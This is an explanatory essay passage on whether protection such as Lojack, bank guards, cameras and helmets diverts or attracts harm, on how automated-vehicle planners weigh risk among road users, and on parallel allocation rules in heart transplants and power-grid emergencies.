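Much like the computer in that experiment, thieves choose one victim over another, often after seeing who has protection. Their possible victims spend money on trackers, cameras and guards. Shavell's theory predicts that thieves will turn to other people when protection is visible but not when it is hidden. Economists have tested both predictions, and for cars they used the same device in both tests.

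### Protection that thieves can't see

Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports that American owners got back 95% of stolen cars that had Lojack, compared with roughly 60% of all stolen cars. The average loss was about $1,000 with the device and $4,000 without it.

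The car carries no sticker, so a thief is just as likely to take a car with Lojack as one without. The device therefore has no diversion effect, but it can still put thieves off stealing cars in general. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, describes a thief who steals a car if

B(1 − P) − JP ≥ C

B is the price a chop shop pays for the stolen car, which it breaks up for parts. P is the chance that the thief fails, J is the thief's loss from going to jail, and C is the effort and expense of finding and taking the car. Lojack raises P only for the cars that have it if thieves can recognize those cars, and otherwise raises P a little for every car on the street.

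A few transmitters can make a large difference to a chop shop. *Lojack*, a set of university lecture slides, calculates that if 3% of cars have one, a shop that takes in 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one car with a transmitter, and a shop that takes in 100 has a 95% chance.

Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt measured the effect in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998). They used data from 1981 to 1994 on 57 American cities with more than 250,000 people. The cities with Lojack had 1.8 car thefts a year per 100 residents, compared with 1.2 across all 57, so looking only at theft rates would have made the device look harmful. They also collected data on each city's economy, policing and age distribution.

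Every three Lojacks installed in a central city prevented an estimated one car theft a year. Five years after the device reached a city, only about 2% of cars had it. In a city with one car for every two people and 1.8 car thefts a year per 100 residents, that coverage would prevent just under a fifth of car thefts. Boston's car theft rate fell by 50% after Lojack arrived, so either coverage there was higher or something else also reduced theft. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, which suggests that car thieves did not simply switch to burglary.

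Most of Lojack's benefit went to people who had not bought it. Ayres and Levitt estimated that buyers received less than 10% of the benefit, and that in high-crime areas one more Lojack could benefit society by up to 15 times its cost. Insured buyers gained even less, because their insurers bore most of the cost of a theft. Some insurers offered discounts, but NBER describes these as far too small to make enough people buy Lojack.

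### Protection that thieves can see

In Mexico, Ford got exclusive use of Lojack and installed it free in certain new models sold in four states, which included the Mexico City and Guadalajara areas. Ford dealers advertised which models had it. The transmitter was still hidden, but thieves could now tell from a car's model and age whether it was likely to have one.

Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied insurers' records of thefts from 1999 to 2004. The study compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for separate trends in each state. Comparing states with and without Lojack, a common approach, could have been misleading because thieves might have moved to the states without it.

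Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, from about 247 a year to 128. In states outside the program, thefts of the same models rose by 52%, or about 22 a year, so roughly 18% of the prevented thefts moved there. In the nearest states, within about 320 kilometers, the theft risk for those models rose by 156%. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear increase in thefts of other models and suggests that thieves were supplying a parts market, which would lead them to look for the same model elsewhere.

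The 18% figure is less certain than it looks. The study estimates 298 fewer thefts a year for other models in the four program states, but the margin of error runs from about 760 fewer to 165 more. The upper end is larger than the entire fall in thefts of protected cars. In the 2008 version of the study, Gonzalez-Navarro concluded that most of the prevented thefts moved to unprotected cars in neighboring states. Both versions show that some theft moved.

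After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the recovery service, and only 60% did. Thieves couldn't see who had paid. The protected models were 44% less likely to attract a thief in their second year, down from 51% in their first. Owners who stopped paying therefore still benefited from most of the deterrent effect, much like the American drivers who never bought Lojack.

A uniformed guard outside a bank is easier to notice than a transmitter. In *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement*, Maheshri and Mastrobuoni (2019) examined 245,712 yearly records of Italian bank branches from 2000 to 2009. Robbers attempted about seven robberies a year for every 100 branches. Comparing branches in the same small area, they found that a guard reduced the risk of robbery by 35 to 40%. Without that comparison, guards appeared to make almost no difference, because banks hired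 them where robberies were most likely.

Over half of that reduction moved to unguarded branches nearby. The effect appeared when they compared branches within squares up to a kilometer across, but not within larger areas. They found no significant increase at nearby branches that already had guards, though in their preferred analysis the estimated difference between guarded and unguarded neighbors was too imprecise to be conclusive.

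The importance of distance may help explain why other researchers have often found little displacement. After a terrorist attack on the main Jewish center in Buenos Aires in 1994, the government gave Jewish institutions 24-hour police protection. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) found that car theft fell sharply where the police stood but did not change appreciably outside that narrow area. Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013), in *Do Police Reduce Crime*, reexamined the case and pointed out that the government had moved police away from unprotected blocks. They found some evidence of displacement but had too little data for a firm conclusion, according to Maheshri and Mastrobuoni.

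Reviews of many crime-prevention projects also suggest that they usually don't displace crime, and that nearby areas sometimes benefit. Thieves may not know exactly where a police patrol ends, so they may avoid neighboring streets too. They can tell much more easily which building a bank guard protects.

### When one guard makes another worthwhile

If robbers avoid guarded banks, each new guard increases the risk to unguarded neighbors and gives them a stronger reason to hire one. In Maheshri and Mastrobuoni's model, a bank hires a guard if

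p(0, g) − p(1, g) > c/L

Here g is the number of neighboring banks with guards, and p is the chance of a robbery without a guard (0) or with one (1). A guard costs c, and a robbery costs the bank L. The left-hand side grows as more neighbors hire guards.

Maheshri and Mastrobuoni put the cost of a guard at €40,000 a year. They calculated that banks could all settle on having no guards if a robbery would cost less than €1.37 million, and on having guards if it would cost more than €662,000. Between those figures, either outcome could last. The banks could therefore end up with too many guards or too few, even though each guard harms unguarded neighbors. They suggest restricting guards in sparsely populated areas, where nearby banks are likely to be unguarded, and requiring them in dense cities.

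A few guarded banks might lead their neighbors to hire guards. But under the harm-minimizing rule, each new helmet gives other riders less reason to wear one, so a few cautious riders would not start a rush to buy helmets.

### Protection that attracts thieves

A security camera makes a house harder to rob, but thieves may also take it as a sign that there is something inside worth stealing. Baumann and Friehe (2012) model this problem in *Private Protection against Crime when Property Value is Private Information*. In their model, owners know what their property is worth, while thieves see only whether a house has protection. Owners with the most to lose buy protection, as in Mikos's argument about burglar alarms, so thieves infer that protected houses contain more.

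Let E<sub>0</sub> be the average value of the property in unprotected houses and E<sub>x</sub> the average in protected ones. A thief can expect to get away with a share s<sub>0</sub> of it from an unprotected house and a smaller share, s<sub>x</sub>, from a protected one. Protection attracts thieves if

s<sub>x</sub>E<sub>x</sub> > s<sub>0</sub>E<sub>0</sub>

Suppose unprotected houses contain $10,000 of valuables on average, and a thief can take half. Houses with cameras contain $30,000 on average, and a thief can take a quarter. A thief can then expect to take $5,000 from an unprotected house and $7,500 from a house with cameras, so thieves prefer houses with cameras. If those houses contained only $15,000, a thief could expect to take $3,750 and would avoid them.

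Thieves who look for the same kind of target get in one another's way, so they don't all go to the protected houses. They spread out until both kinds of house pay equally well. With the model's crowding parameter at the middle of its range, houses with cameras in the first example would suffer 50% more thefts. A camera halves what each thief takes, but because of the extra thefts, it lowers its owner's total expected loss by only a quarter.

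When thieves prefer protected houses, each camera draws some of them away from the neighbors. Owners don't count that benefit, so fewer of them buy cameras than would be best for owners as a group. If thieves could see what every house contained, they would learn nothing about a house's value from its camera, and the camera would only drive them to other houses. Owners would then buy too much protection.

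Thieves' attraction to houses with cameras is the closest match to the helmet problem, especially as Baumann and Friehe's main model keeps the number of thieves fixed. But thieves are drawn to what the camera reveals about the house, and they would rather find the same valuables without the camera. A harm-minimizing car steers toward a rider because of the helmet itself. Better information about houses would stop cameras from attracting thieves, whereas better information about helmets would make the car hit helmeted riders more consistently.

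The evidence that protection attracts burglars is thin. Nottingham Trent University's *Research reveals best burglary deterrents, and identifies those most at risk* (2019) reports that burglar alarms overall "confer no protection". That could happen if alarms attract about as many burglars as they repel, but also if burglars ignore them or if people buy alarms because they already face a high risk.

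Baumann and Friehe cite American figures showing 16.7 burglaries per thousand households with incomes of at least $75,000, compared with 32.8 for those earning $15,000 to $25,000. Richer households also spend more on protection. If protection attracts burglars, the effect is therefore not strong enough to make richer households the more frequent victims, though it could still cancel some of the benefit of their protection.

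### Who gains when protection is visible

The table compares these cases with the two rules for automated cars. Its last column compares what people buy with what would be best for everyone who might become a victim.

| Protection | Can whoever picks the victim see it? | Effect on other people | Amount people buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lojack in the United States | No | Fewer thefts | Too little |
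| Lojack in Mexico | Yes, from the model | More thefts of the same models in other states | Tends to be too much |
| Italian bank guards | Yes | More robberies at unguarded banks nearby | Too much or too little |
| Cameras that attract thieves | Yes | Fewer thefts | Too little |
| Helmets, harm-minimizing car | Yes | Less harm in forced choices | Too little |
| Helmets, protection-blind car | No | None | About right |

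If thieves can see protection and avoid it, its owner gains partly at other people's expense and has a reason to buy too much. The owner has a reason to buy too little if visible protection attracts harm, because other people then benefit from it. Hidden protection neither diverts nor attracts harm, so the result depends on its other effects. Lojack, for example, deters theft in general, but buyers have no reason to count that benefit to strangers. A helmet that the car ignores gives strangers no such benefit.

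Hiding Lojack from thieves is thus a useful precedent for hiding helmets from a car, although the secrecy serves a different purpose. Hiding Lojack extends its benefit to drivers who never bought it, while hiding helmets keeps the car from protecting bareheaded riders by putting helmeted ones at greater risk.

### Thieves can give up

A thief who finds stealing too risky can stop. In Mexico, an estimated four-fifths or so of the prevented thefts did not move to the same models elsewhere, and in Italy a little under half of the prevented robberies did not move to nearby banks. When an AI must choose whom to harm, however, there is always a victim, so whenever a helmet changes who that is, displacement is 100%.

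The difference also affects how much protection is best. When Baumann and Friehe let the number of thieves vary, they could no longer say in general whether owners would buy too much protection or too little, because protection might change how many people chose to steal.

A thief usually gains more when the victim loses more, so protection that limits the loss makes a target less appealing. A harm-minimizing car is designed to choose the smallest loss, so protection makes a person more likely to be hit. The studies of Mexican cars and Italian banks therefore support the idea that harm moves in response to visible protection, but with helmets it would move toward the protected person instead of away.

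The evidence is also mixed on whether possible victims respond. Gonzalez-Navarro found that the Mexican models with Lojack did not gain market share before Ford ended the program in 2006, although buyers got the device free and it cut the risk of theft by about half. Theft was a small part of the decision to buy a car, since thieves took only about seven in every thousand cars a year and insured owners had less to lose. Banks seem to have been more attentive. In 2000, among neighboring pairs of branches with at least one guard, over 40% had guards at both, about twice what Maheshri and Mastrobuoni expected by chance. Some of that similarity must come from facing the same local crime, but banks also keep records of robberies and review their security as a business expense. A motorcyclist deciding whether to wear a helmet is probably more like the car buyer than the bank.

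## Do automated vehicles make these choices?

Motorcyclists lose nothing by wearing a helmet if no car takes helmets into account. The incentive objection therefore depends on whether automated vehicles react to other people's protection, and on how often they have to choose whom to hit. Researchers have published the formulas behind several experimental systems, so anyone can check what those systems react to. For driverless taxis on the road, the best public evidence is crash counts.

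### How a planner compares paths

A *planner* is the part of the software that works out where the car should go next. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich describe a planner they built to spread risk among road users. It works in four steps.

1. The planner generates many possible paths from the car's current position and estimates the risk that each path creates for each road user.
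2. It checks every path against a *maximum acceptable risk*. The car may take a path above that limit only if it has no other option.
3. It gives each acceptable path a cost that combines risk, comfort and progress toward the destination. If no path is acceptable, it considers risk alone.
4. It picks the path with the lowest cost, follows it for a moment and starts again.

The planner described in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) repeats its planning cycle ten times a second. It has no special mode for forced choices, which are just moments when every available path is dangerous.

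The risk to a person is the chance of a collision, p, multiplied by the harm it would do, H. To find p, a neural network predicts where each road user is likely to be, and the planner calculates the chance that the car will be in the same place. If R<sub>i</sub> is the risk to road user i and there are n road users, the planner works out three quantities for each path:

J<sub>B</sub> = (Σ R<sub>i</sub>) / n

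J<sub>E</sub> = (Σ |R<sub>i</sub> − R<sub>j</sub>|) / (number of pairs)

J<sub>M</sub> = (largest H<sub>i</sub>)<sup>γ</sup>

J<sub>B</sub> is the average risk, so a car that considered nothing else would follow Goodall's instruction to minimize expected harm. J<sub>E</sub> is the average difference in risk between two road users, and J<sub>M</sub> is the worst injury anyone could suffer, however unlikely. H lies between 0 and 1, so raising it to a power γ of at least 1 keeps the third quantity from swamping the other two. The planner adds them up with weights:

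J = w<sub>B</sub>J<sub>B</sub> + w<sub>E</sub>J<sub>E</sub> + w<sub>M</sub>J<sub>M</sub>

Geisslinger combines the three because each can go wrong alone. Minimizing average risk can put all of it on one person. Equalizing risk alone would mean choosing the same high risk for two people over slightly different low risks. Looking only at the worst injury might lead a car to avoid a remote chance of a severe injury by accepting a much greater chance of a slightly milder one.

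Geisslinger also considered letting the car choose at random but rejected the idea, because a planner's job is to find the best path and it would be hard to justify taking another. A planner that made a new random choice ten times a second could also waver between two riders, so it would have to choose once and keep to the result.

### What the harm estimate includes

Harm in this planner means the probability of a serious injury, which the Munich team estimated from American crash records. It depends mainly on Δv, the sudden change in speed that a road user undergoes. If A and B collide, the change for A is

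Δv<sub>A</sub> = m<sub>B</sub> / (m<sub>A</sub> + m<sub>B</sub>) × √(v<sub>A</sub>² + v<sub>B</sub>² − 2v<sub>A</sub>v<sub>B</sub> cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed of one relative to the other, and the fraction gives more of the change to whichever is lighter. The harm to A is then

H = 1 / (1 + e<sup>c<sub>0</sub> − c<sub>1</sub>Δv − c<sub>area</sub></sup>)

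The values of c come from the crash records, and c<sub>area</sub> depends on where the impact lands. The team made separate estimates for protected road users, such as people in cars and trucks, and unprotected ones, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Unprotected people suffer more harm from the same change in speed.

These formulas don't include helmets. Two motorcyclists with the same weight, speed and angle of impact get the same estimate whether or not they wear helmets, so the planner follows a protection-blind rule in the helmet case. The reason is a lack of information, not concern about incentives. Geisslinger explains that a car has no data on what safety equipment another vehicle has, how many people are inside or where they sit.

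In the crash records, impacts on the driver's side looked worse than impacts on the passenger's side because the driver's seat is more often occupied. A planner that used this difference would have been more likely to hit other cars on the passenger's side, so the team also made the estimate the same for both sides.

The formula still includes mass, which Geisslinger uses partly to reflect how well a vehicle protects the people inside. Suppose an automated car weighing 2,000 kg must hit one of three vehicles, each at a relative speed of 18 meters per second (about 65 km/h). The table uses invented values of c<sub>0</sub> = 5, c<sub>1</sub> = 0.25 and c<sub>area</sub> = 0.

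| Vehicle hit | Its change in speed (m/s) | Harm to its occupants | Automated car's change in speed (m/s) | Harm to automated car's occupants | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, 1,000 kg | 12 | 0.12 | 6 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Larger car, 2,000 kg | 9 | 0.06 | 9 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Truck, 16,000 kg | 2 | 0.01 | 16 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The automated car hits the larger car instead of the small one, although nobody programmed it to prefer heavier vehicles. The two vehicles' changes in speed always add up to 18, and over this range each further unit does more harm than the last. Harm is therefore lowest when the two changes are equal, which happens when both vehicles weigh the same. The equality and worst-injury terms also favor hitting the larger car.

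The automated car avoids the truck because hitting it would badly hurt the car's own passengers. But driverless taxis sometimes travel empty. An empty car that ignored damage to itself would compare only the figures in the third column, and would hit the truck.

So someone who trades a small car for a larger one could become the more likely victim, even though the planner has no information about safety ratings. The planner's responsibility principle would add to this effect. It gives slightly less weight to risks borne by motor vehicles, by an amount that depends on their mass, because heavy vehicles bring more danger into traffic.

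The Munich team tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish version that considered only the car's own risk and a standard version that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less risk than the selfish one, while the car's own risk was similar. There were few collisions, and the harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under both versions.

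The other road users in these simulations followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so the team left the responsibility principle out of the test. Its discount for heavy vehicles therefore remains untested. TUM (2023) announced that the next step would be to try the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR.

### A planner that learns

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, adopted the Munich team's harm formula and its three risk terms but used them differently. Their system, EthicAR, learns by *reinforcement learning*, in which software improves through trial and error by collecting rewards and penalties. It learns to collect as much reward as possible for driving well, subject to the condition

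D ≤ η

where D is the expected total of J over a drive, with later moments counting for less, and η is a limit that the researchers set. They trained it on 1,300 traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings and tested it on 75 others, all in a simulator. The table shows the average risks in the test, with the strictest limit for the two versions that had one.

| What the system tried to limit | Risk to the automated car | Risk to others |
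|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Its own risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Everyone's risk, using all three terms | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Considering other people made the car itself safer too, probably because smoother, more cautious driving helps everyone. The gap between the last two rows is uncertain because there were only 75 scenes and, in the last row, the risk to others varied between scenes by about as much as its average.

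EthicAR can't make the calculation in the three-vehicle example while it drives. Mass affects the penalties during training, but afterward the system receives only the positions and relative speeds of the eight nearest vehicles and up to four pedestrians or cyclists. It can't tell a heavy car from a light one or detect a helmet. It can distinguish vehicles from pedestrians and cyclists, and during training it lost 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist but only 10 for hitting a vehicle. So it can respond to the protection a car body provides, but not to differences in protection between cars.

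### How other people see the car

A car may have plenty of room to cut in front of another vehicle and still alarm its driver by appearing from a blind spot. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* addresses this by estimating each risk twice, once from the automated car's position and once from the other road user's. If J<sub>e</sub> is the car's own risk cost and J<sub>a</sub> is the cost from everyone else's perspective, the collective cost is

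J<sub>c</sub> = (J<sub>e</sub> + J<sub>a</sub>) / 2

The researchers simulated 683 scenarios, of which 547 were at a T-junction, 71 involved merging and 65 came from recordings of an American highway. Compared with minimizing J<sub>e</sub> alone, minimizing J<sub>c</sub> raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. Minimizing J<sub>a</sub> alone had the worst overall results because it exposed the car to so much danger.

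This planner estimates severity from the energy of the collision, so it also doesn't account for helmets. But it does respond to how well other people can predict what the car will do, which resembles a precaution. In one merging scenario, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers were fairly certain of its movements, but slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind them when they were less certain.

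The researchers set these levels of certainty by hand. If a real car inferred them from whether a driver was watching the road, the car would leave less room for attentive drivers than for distracted ones. Watching the road would then be a little like having visible protection under the harm-minimizing rule, because the car would come closer to people who took care.

### What crash records show

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, they were in 841 (82%) fewer crashes that injured someone and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The injury-crash figures imply that Waymo's cars were in about 185 such crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles.

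The crashes that do happen also seem to be milder. Figures in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) imply that Waymo's cars had about 155 injury crashes over that distance, of which about three were serious. Human drivers would have had about 860, including 48 serious ones. About 2% of Waymo's injury crashes were therefore serious, compared with 5 to 6% for human drivers, though three crashes are too few for a precise rate. Milder crashes mean that less is at stake if a car has to choose whom to hit.

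Motorcyclists have also benefited. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found that Waymo vehicles had 82% fewer crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists and 92% fewer with pedestrians.

Counts like these can't show whether a car ever chose between victims, because they leave out the paths the software rejected. They also include crashes that other drivers caused, in which the Waymo car may have had no choice to make. But they do set an upper limit on how often forced choices can have injured anyone. If automated cars drove one mile in every hundred and crashed at Waymo's rate, they would be involved in fewer than two of every thousand injury crashes, and forced choices would account for a fraction of those. That is far below the level at which riders in the worked example began to give up their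 helmets. The upper limit would rise as automated cars replaced human drivers, because ordinary crashes would also become rarer.

Developers can avoid most of these choices by making the car brake in its lane, as Hölzer recommends, because a car that only brakes doesn't need to compare one rider with another.

### Why forced choices should be rare

*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics of trolley problems argue automated vehicles are unlikely to face such stark choices in routine driving. There is good reason to agree, since a forced choice requires an emergency that the car can't escape, at least two possible victims within reach, and enough time and tire grip to steer toward one of them. These requirements conflict, because a car with time to choose a victim often has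 time to avoid hitting anyone.

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) simulated 1,880 emergencies at a T-junction with different speeds, road grip and time before impact. Evasive steering avoided a collision in 81% of cases and lowered the average impact speed to 9.0 km/h, from 18.9 km/h with braking alone. An intermediate mode for limiting the damage applied in only 1.9% of the feasible conditions, because stopping and steering clear were about equally difficult at this junction. The 1.9% isn't a share of real crashes, and other road layouts could give a very different figure.

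The car may also have too little information to choose well. Tolksdorf (2026) points out that a car that detects a pedestrian late has had little time to observe their movement, so it may predict their path badly and react wrongly. If a car can't reliably predict where a rider will be in half a second, information about what the rider is wearing is of little use.

However, better engineering could add some forced choices, because a car that can steer well in an emergency, rather than only brake, can sometimes choose whom to hit.

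### Small risks in everyday driving

Even if forced choices almost never happen, a planner constantly distributes risk. Geisslinger's example is a car driving between a truck and a cyclist. Moving toward the cyclist increases the cyclist's risk, while moving toward the truck increases the risk to the car's own passengers. At ten decisions a second, the car makes 36,000 such adjustments an hour. Li and Okhrin argue that attention to rare dilemmas obscures the ordinary decisions about following distance and when to yield that together determine street safety.

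In one of their test scenes, the car is behind a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The version of the system without a limit on risk tried to overtake and came uncomfortably close to the cyclist, while EthicAR stayed behind. Suryana and colleagues asked 18 experts about a similar case, in which a passenger must get to a meeting on time and a double yellow line forbids overtaking. The experts consistently put safety first but were more flexible about traffic rules.

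Helmets could matter more in these everyday decisions than in forced choices. Suppose a planner with a maximum acceptable risk, R<sub>max</sub>, did take helmets into account. It could accept any path for which p × H is no more than R<sub>max</sub>, so the highest chance of a collision it could accept is

p = R<sub>max</sub> / H

If a helmet lowers H from 100 to 60, as in the main worked example, p can be two-thirds higher before the rider's expected harm reaches what it would be without the helmet. If the car passed faster or closer up to that limit, its passengers would get the helmet's benefit by arriving sooner.

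Now suppose that a share s of a bareheaded rider's accidents involve cars that always drive up to this limit. With the example's other numbers and no forced choices at all, wearing a helmet for a year is worth

0.4(1 − s) − 0.15

A rider with no such cars around gains 0.25 a year. The gain disappears when s reaches 0.625, or five accidents in eight. That is a worst case, because cars would usually stay well below the limit, and the planners described above don't consider helmets. But this behavior would be harder to defend than the harm-minimizing rule, because the helmeted rider would bear extra risk only to save someone time, not to spare another person a worse injury.

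Companies might be tempted to let their vehicles shift harm onto motorcyclists, since their passengers, unlike motorcyclists, are paying customers. Lim and Taeihagh (2019) warned in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs* that developers could have incentives to design algorithms that discriminate between groups of road users.

### Records that would settle the question

To find out how often protection changes what a car does, investigators would need records of the paths its planner evaluated and the harm it estimated for each. The Munich planner's public code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, already saves such records in log files for every run and includes a tool for extracting the risk values. The logs for all 2,000 scenarios take up about 200 gigabytes.

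A regulator could search similar logs from cars on the road for every emergency in which the car could have hit either of two people. The number of these emergencies per million miles would show how common forced choices are. The regulator could then change one detail in each record, such as removing a rider's helmet or replacing a heavy car with a light one, and run the planner again. The share of reruns in which the car takes a different path would show how strongly it reacts to protection. The regulator could also test ordinary overtaking by comparing the gap the car leaves for the same rider with and without a helmet.

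This method would also work for a system like EthicAR, whose preferences nobody can read from a formula after training. If the car's path never changed in 3,000 reruns, investigators could be 95% confident that protection changes the path in fewer than one such emergency in 1,000. Crashes alone would provide far too few cases, so investigators would also need logs of near misses, in which the car had to choose between two dangerous paths and nobody was hurt.

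## Fire, flood, power, medicine and computing

Automated cars probably face forced choices too rarely to change what many motorcyclists wear. Other systems face them often. Whenever a donor heart goes to one patient, another keeps waiting, and a grid operator that runs short of power has to choose whose supply to cut. A rule that spares whoever would suffer most could discourage precaution much more in these cases than on the road.

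### A five-question test

Five questions help to distinguish a serious incentive problem from a minor one.

1. Is the harm unavoidable, and can the system decide who bears it?
2. Does the system see people's protection and direct harm toward those who have it?
3. Did those people choose their protection?
4. Do the people who bear the harm go unpaid?
5. Do forced choices account for much of what the protection is worth to its owner?

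The problem is serious if all five answers are yes, and a single no usually reduces or removes it. The table shows the results of the test for the helmet and five other kinds of protection.

| Protection | Can the system decide who bears the harm? | Does it steer harm toward the protected? | Chosen? | Unpaid? | Are forced choices much of its value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helmet, harm-minimizing car | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | No |
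| Heart pump, US transplant list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backup generator at a data center | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Probably not |
| Raised house in a Missouri floodway | Yes | No | Yes | Paid in advance | Probably |
| Roof beneath a failing drone | Yes | In some models | Not because of drones | Unclear | No |
| Frequent saving on a shared computer (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to the operator | Possibly |

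### When precaution attracts help

Minimizing harm can also favor careful people. Suppose a wildfire threatens two houses and a crew can defend only one. One house has had the brush around it cleared by its owner, and has a 50% chance of burning, or 10% if the crew defends it. The other is overgrown and has a 90% chance of burning, or 70% with the crew. A crew that wants to save the most property goes to the cleared house, because it can lower the risk there by 40 percentage points instead of 20. Clearing the brush therefore both lowers the house's risk and gets it the crew's protection.

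The result changes if clearing works well enough. If the cleared house had only a 10% chance of burning without the crew's help, the crew could lower its risk by at most 10 percentage points and would do more good at the overgrown house.

These numbers are invented, and a real crew would use its own judgment, but the same distinction applies to software. People who take precautions get more help when those precautions make the help more effective, and less when they make it less necessary. Sescon's analysis of the Samaritan's dilemma depended on a similar distinction between aid that adds to people's own efforts and aid that replaces them.

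### Heart pumps and the transplant list

The clearest documented case of a rule that discourages protection comes from American heart transplants. A *left ventricular assist device* is an implanted pump that helps a failing heart circulate blood. Patients can wait at home with the pump for a transplant. Messick (2025), in *Escalation of Status for Time on Left Ventricular Assist Device*, reports that about 64% of patients with the newest type survive for at least five years. Messick wrote this briefing for the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating donor organs in the United States.

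Until October 2018, there were three levels of priority for a heart transplant, and most candidates were in the highest, according to *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy*. OPTN replaced them with six levels, called statuses, to get hearts to the most urgent patients first. Patients who were stable on an implanted pump used to have the second-highest priority and now start at status 4. Software ranks the candidates for each heart, but doctors choose the treatment and can ask for exceptions.

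The reasoning is the same as for minimizing harm, since somebody has to wait and stable pump patients can wait more safely than most. Messick reports that their death rate at status 4 was two deaths per 100 years of waiting. Pump patients with right heart failure, who rank higher, had a rate of 17, though this is based on only three deaths.

But the stable patients wait much longer. A hospital's transplant program can raise a stable pump patient to status 3 for 30 days at its discretion. The median time to transplant was 47 days for patients raised this way and 481 days for those at status 4, though both groups had low death rates.

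The new rule also judged urgency partly by the treatment a patient was receiving. Patients with certain temporary devices, such as a balloon pump in the main artery, could go straight to status 2. These devices usually keep patients in the hospital. In an article that Messick cites, the physicians Ambardekar and Hoffman pointed out that programs had a reason to choose a treatment that brought higher priority even when another might have worked as well.

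Transplant programs did change their choices. Varshney and colleagues, whom Messick also cites, studied patients in cardiogenic shock, an emergency in which the heart can't pump enough blood. In the year after the rule changed, use of temporary devices rose at transplant centers but not in other cardiac intensive care units. New medical evidence favoring the devices would probably have affected both, so the comparison suggests that the rule was responsible.

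In *Potential Impact of the OPTN Status Escalation Policy*, Ahn, Attia and colleagues (2026) counted 1,644 candidates with implanted pumps in October 2018 and 1,335 in June 2025. The total fell by only 19% because candidates with old pumps had accumulated on the list. The number of candidates who had had a pump for less than six years fell by 31%, from 1,614 to 1,116.

Some doctors began to call the pump a "bridge to nowhere", because the most realistic way for a patient to move up the list was to suffer a complication. Messick cites Barghash and colleagues' finding that the share of pump patients who went on to a transplant fell from 35% to 18.6%. The nickname is still an exaggeration. Ahn and colleagues studied 4,967 candidates who received their pumps after the change, and 58% of them got a heart with the pump in place. This figure is higher than 18.6% probably in part because the study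 included only patients on the waiting list, and programs don't always list a pump patient who seems unlikely to get a heart.

A response is more likely in this case than in the helmet case. Every pump patient on the list competes for each suitable heart, so low priority affects them constantly. The specialists who choose the treatment also know the rules, which makes them more like the Italian banks that hired guards than like motorcyclists. But the response was partly a move toward treatments that the rule rewarded, so it doesn't show how many programs would have given up implanted pumps if the only change had been lower priority for pump patients.

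The rule had benefits too. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* looked at high-urgency candidates, except those on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs. Fewer of them died or deteriorated on the list after 2018, and survival three years after a transplant was similar. Some of the improvement could have come from programs giving temporary devices to less sick patients, which would make the high-urgency group healthier on average. But the study also found signs that candidates had become sicker before surgery, which is evidence against that explanation.

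OPTN later made it harder to get status 2 for a patient by using a temporary device. Since September 17, 2025, a program requesting that status for a patient on a balloon pump or a similar device has had to show that drugs to strengthen the heartbeat failed first (OPTN, 2025). To keep the patient at status 2, the program must also show that the patient can't manage on the drugs without the device.

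Under another rule change, due to take effect in September 2026, stable pump patients gain priority over time, moving to status 3 after six years with a pump and to status 2 after eight. This is unlikely to persuade many people to choose a pump. Ahn and colleagues found that only 47 of 3,779 patients (1.2%) were still on the list six years after getting a pump. Most of the others had received a heart, died or left the list for another reason, and many had suffered complications.

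Promotion after two and four years would be a stronger incentive, but in June 2025 it would have moved 22% of the waiting list up at once, compared with less than 5% under the six-and-eight-year rule. The committee that wrote the rule chose the longer periods to protect the sicker patients already at statuses 2 and 3. Some members thought that even these periods risked putting healthy patients ahead of unwell ones. A designer who wants to encourage helmets faces the same trade-off when deciding how often a car should hit the rider without one.

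### Backup generators in a power shortage

A customer with a generator can keep running without grid power, so a grid operator does the least harm by calling on that customer before it cuts off a household. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) allows this for new or expanded sites that would use more than 75 megawatts, such as large data centers. These sites must tell their utility about backup generators that can supply at least half their demand. In an emergency, once the grid operator has used nearly all the help it can buy on the market, it can have the utility order those sites to run their generators or use less power.

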